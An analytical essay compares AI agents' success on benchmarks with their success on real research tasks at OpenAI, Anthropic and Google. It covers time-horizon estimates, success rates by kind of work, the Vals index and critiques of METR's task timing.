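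OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), one of two reports on how the company's staff use coding agents, announced that it had built an automated "research intern". With a person directing it, the intern could do clearly specified research jobs, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

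An AI classifier produced these figures by reading records of real sessions, estimating how long a person would have needed, and judging whether the agent had succeeded. This avoids the artificial tasks of a benchmark, but the scoring is less exact. OpenAI also left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, so the published rates are too high if those sessions failed more often than the rest.

The second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* of November, is the source of the increases described earlier, from 23% to 46% on two- to four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four- to eight-hour tasks. It also shows that success varies with the kind of work. The table adds figures from the same report, as given in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.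 Some rows are broad categories and others are single tasks, so they may overlap.

| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

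The last row is surprising because these models score best on programming in public tests. Code that serves a model to millions of users has to fit a large existing system and run fast on particular hardware, which is much harder than writing a new program that passes its tests. TechRadar also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of time to correct.

OpenAI's researchers still value the agents highly. To keep them for three months, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The questions were hypothetical and the researchers build the product, but they also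 use the agents heavily. In October, the median researcher's agents used $2,400 of computation a day at list prices.

Anthropic uses a looser measure. Infobae reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. "Led" here means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

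*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, found no significant overall acceleration of the company's AI research. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. Google also published success rates by task length, which the technology writer Ramez Naam compared with OpenAI's.

### Naam's 16 minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Benchmarks suggest about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. These estimates use a rule of thumb, cited by Naam, that the time horizon at 80% success doubles for every five points on the ECI. Naam also found that the gap was growing, because OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted.

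Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for requests that were ambiguous or impossible and for faults in the agents' tools. A rough calculation from OpenAI's two published success rates shows how much depends on such choices. If each range of task lengths counts as its middle value, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a logistic curve through the two rates gives these horizons:

| Month | At 50% success | At 80% success |
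|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

This calculation uses only two points and makes no adjustment, so its match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck. But it supports Naam's observation that the 80% horizon has grown slowly, and it shows that the growth rate depends on the success threshold. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is faster than METR's original trend, while the 80% horizon grew by less than a third.

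The gap between the two horizons widened because success now depends less on the length of a task. Agents complete 79% of one kind of work and 25% of another, and a longer task of the first kind may be easier for them than a shorter task of the second. When the kind of work matters more than its length, the 80% horizon across all tasks becomes very short, even though agents can reliably do some tasks that take hours. As OpenAI warns, staff may also have changed what they delegate. If researchers began to delegate harder requests of every length, the 80% horizon could stay the same while the agents improved.

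Impossible requests have a similar effect. If 10% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Correcting for this in the same calculation would lengthen October's 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 26, which is still far below nine hours.

In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania used Naam's chart to answer a critic called Mouthy Infidel, who had argued that METR's data, the ECI and other measures all show exponential growth and that extending these trends implies very short timelines. Naam's figures are a good reason not to equate a benchmark's hours with hours of office work. They are weaker evidence against rapid growth, because the 50% figures from the same company also grew exponentially. Naam notes that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, so it would close within a few years if performance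 on real work improved as fast as performance on benchmarks.

### A test of business tasks

Benchmark designers have also tried to bring their tasks closer to paid work. The Vals index tests agents on finance, coding, law and tax, and weights the results by each sector's share of the US economy. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* gives the scores from October 2026:

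| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 68.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 Max | 58.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 55.0% |

Gemini scored 31 points below the maximum, but its score doesn't show how many of those points a qualified accountant or lawyer would earn. Weighting sectors by size also doesn't make the index a measure of economic value, because its tasks may be unlike most of the work in those sectors.

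iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*, citing Bloomberg, reports that some Google employees doubted whether the top-scoring model's benchmark results matched its real abilities. They found its programming uneven, for instance when it built websites and apps. Other employees believed that Google had caught up with its rivals. A few anonymous opinions are weak evidence, but they fit Google's own finding that the model had not greatly sped up its research.

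Even the price of a job can be a poor guide to whether a model can do it. METR (2026) mentions that OpenAI found no correlation between the pay for freelance programming tasks and models' success on them, although pay should roughly reflect the hours a task takes. The note leaves this unexplained.

### Where the gap comes from

Part of the gap between performance on tests and at work comes from how it is measured. METR's times come from skilled programmers who had not seen the project before, while OpenAI's and Google's staff work on systems they know well. Naam cites an estimate that an expert can be up to ten times as fast. A full tenfold difference would reduce the 33-fold gap at OpenAI to about 3.3-fold, or less than two doublings. The true correction could be much smaller, since ten is the top of the range.

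Witkin's *Against the METR graph* gives further reasons to distrust METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans. METR recruited its testers mainly through its staff's professional contacts and had only about three successful attempts per task. It paid testers by the hour, which rewards slow work, though it also paid bonuses for finishing faster than others. Such errors would make all the horizons too long or too short, but they would not by themselves make progress look exponential.

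Real work also differs from test tasks in ways that better timing would not correct. METR's original tasks were scored automatically, seldom carried a penalty for a single mistake, and took place in settings that only the agent changed. METR rated the longer tasks for "messiness", meaning how closely they resembled real work in such respects, and Witkin points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. The figure shows that messy work was harder for those models, but they date from early 2025 or before, so it doesn't measure how well current models do. Lee adds that goals at work can change during a project and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Benchmark designers have to set the goal and the criteria for a good result before the test begins.

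Some of these differences are bottlenecks. When an engineer has to step in once during a six-hour task, the agent may have done nearly all the work but still cannot finish alone. A better harness could help if the agent lacked a fact about the company's systems, but if it chose the wrong approach, it needs better judgement, which is harder to train because nobody can score it automatically. OpenAI's count of interventions does not separate these cases, though its staff complain that agents lack research taste.

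Poor vision seems to be another bottleneck, because it affects both very short and very long tasks. Most of the errors on *Humanity's First Exam* were visual. METR found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on computer tasks that require looking at the screen than on its software tasks, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. Better perception could therefore raise success rates on many kinds of office work, while further gains in mathematics or programming would help little with that work.

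The rest of the gap is demonstrated room for improvement, since employees already do these tasks. How much of it agents can close depends on how fast they improve at the work they now do worst. OpenAI could show this by publishing the success rate for each kind of work every few months, using a fixed set of past tasks so that changes in what employees delegate don't affect the result. If the 25% success rate for serving code rose as quickly as the overall rate has, the weakness would be temporary. If it stayed near 25% while scores on programming benchmarks kept rising, those benchmarks would be failing to measure something the job requires.
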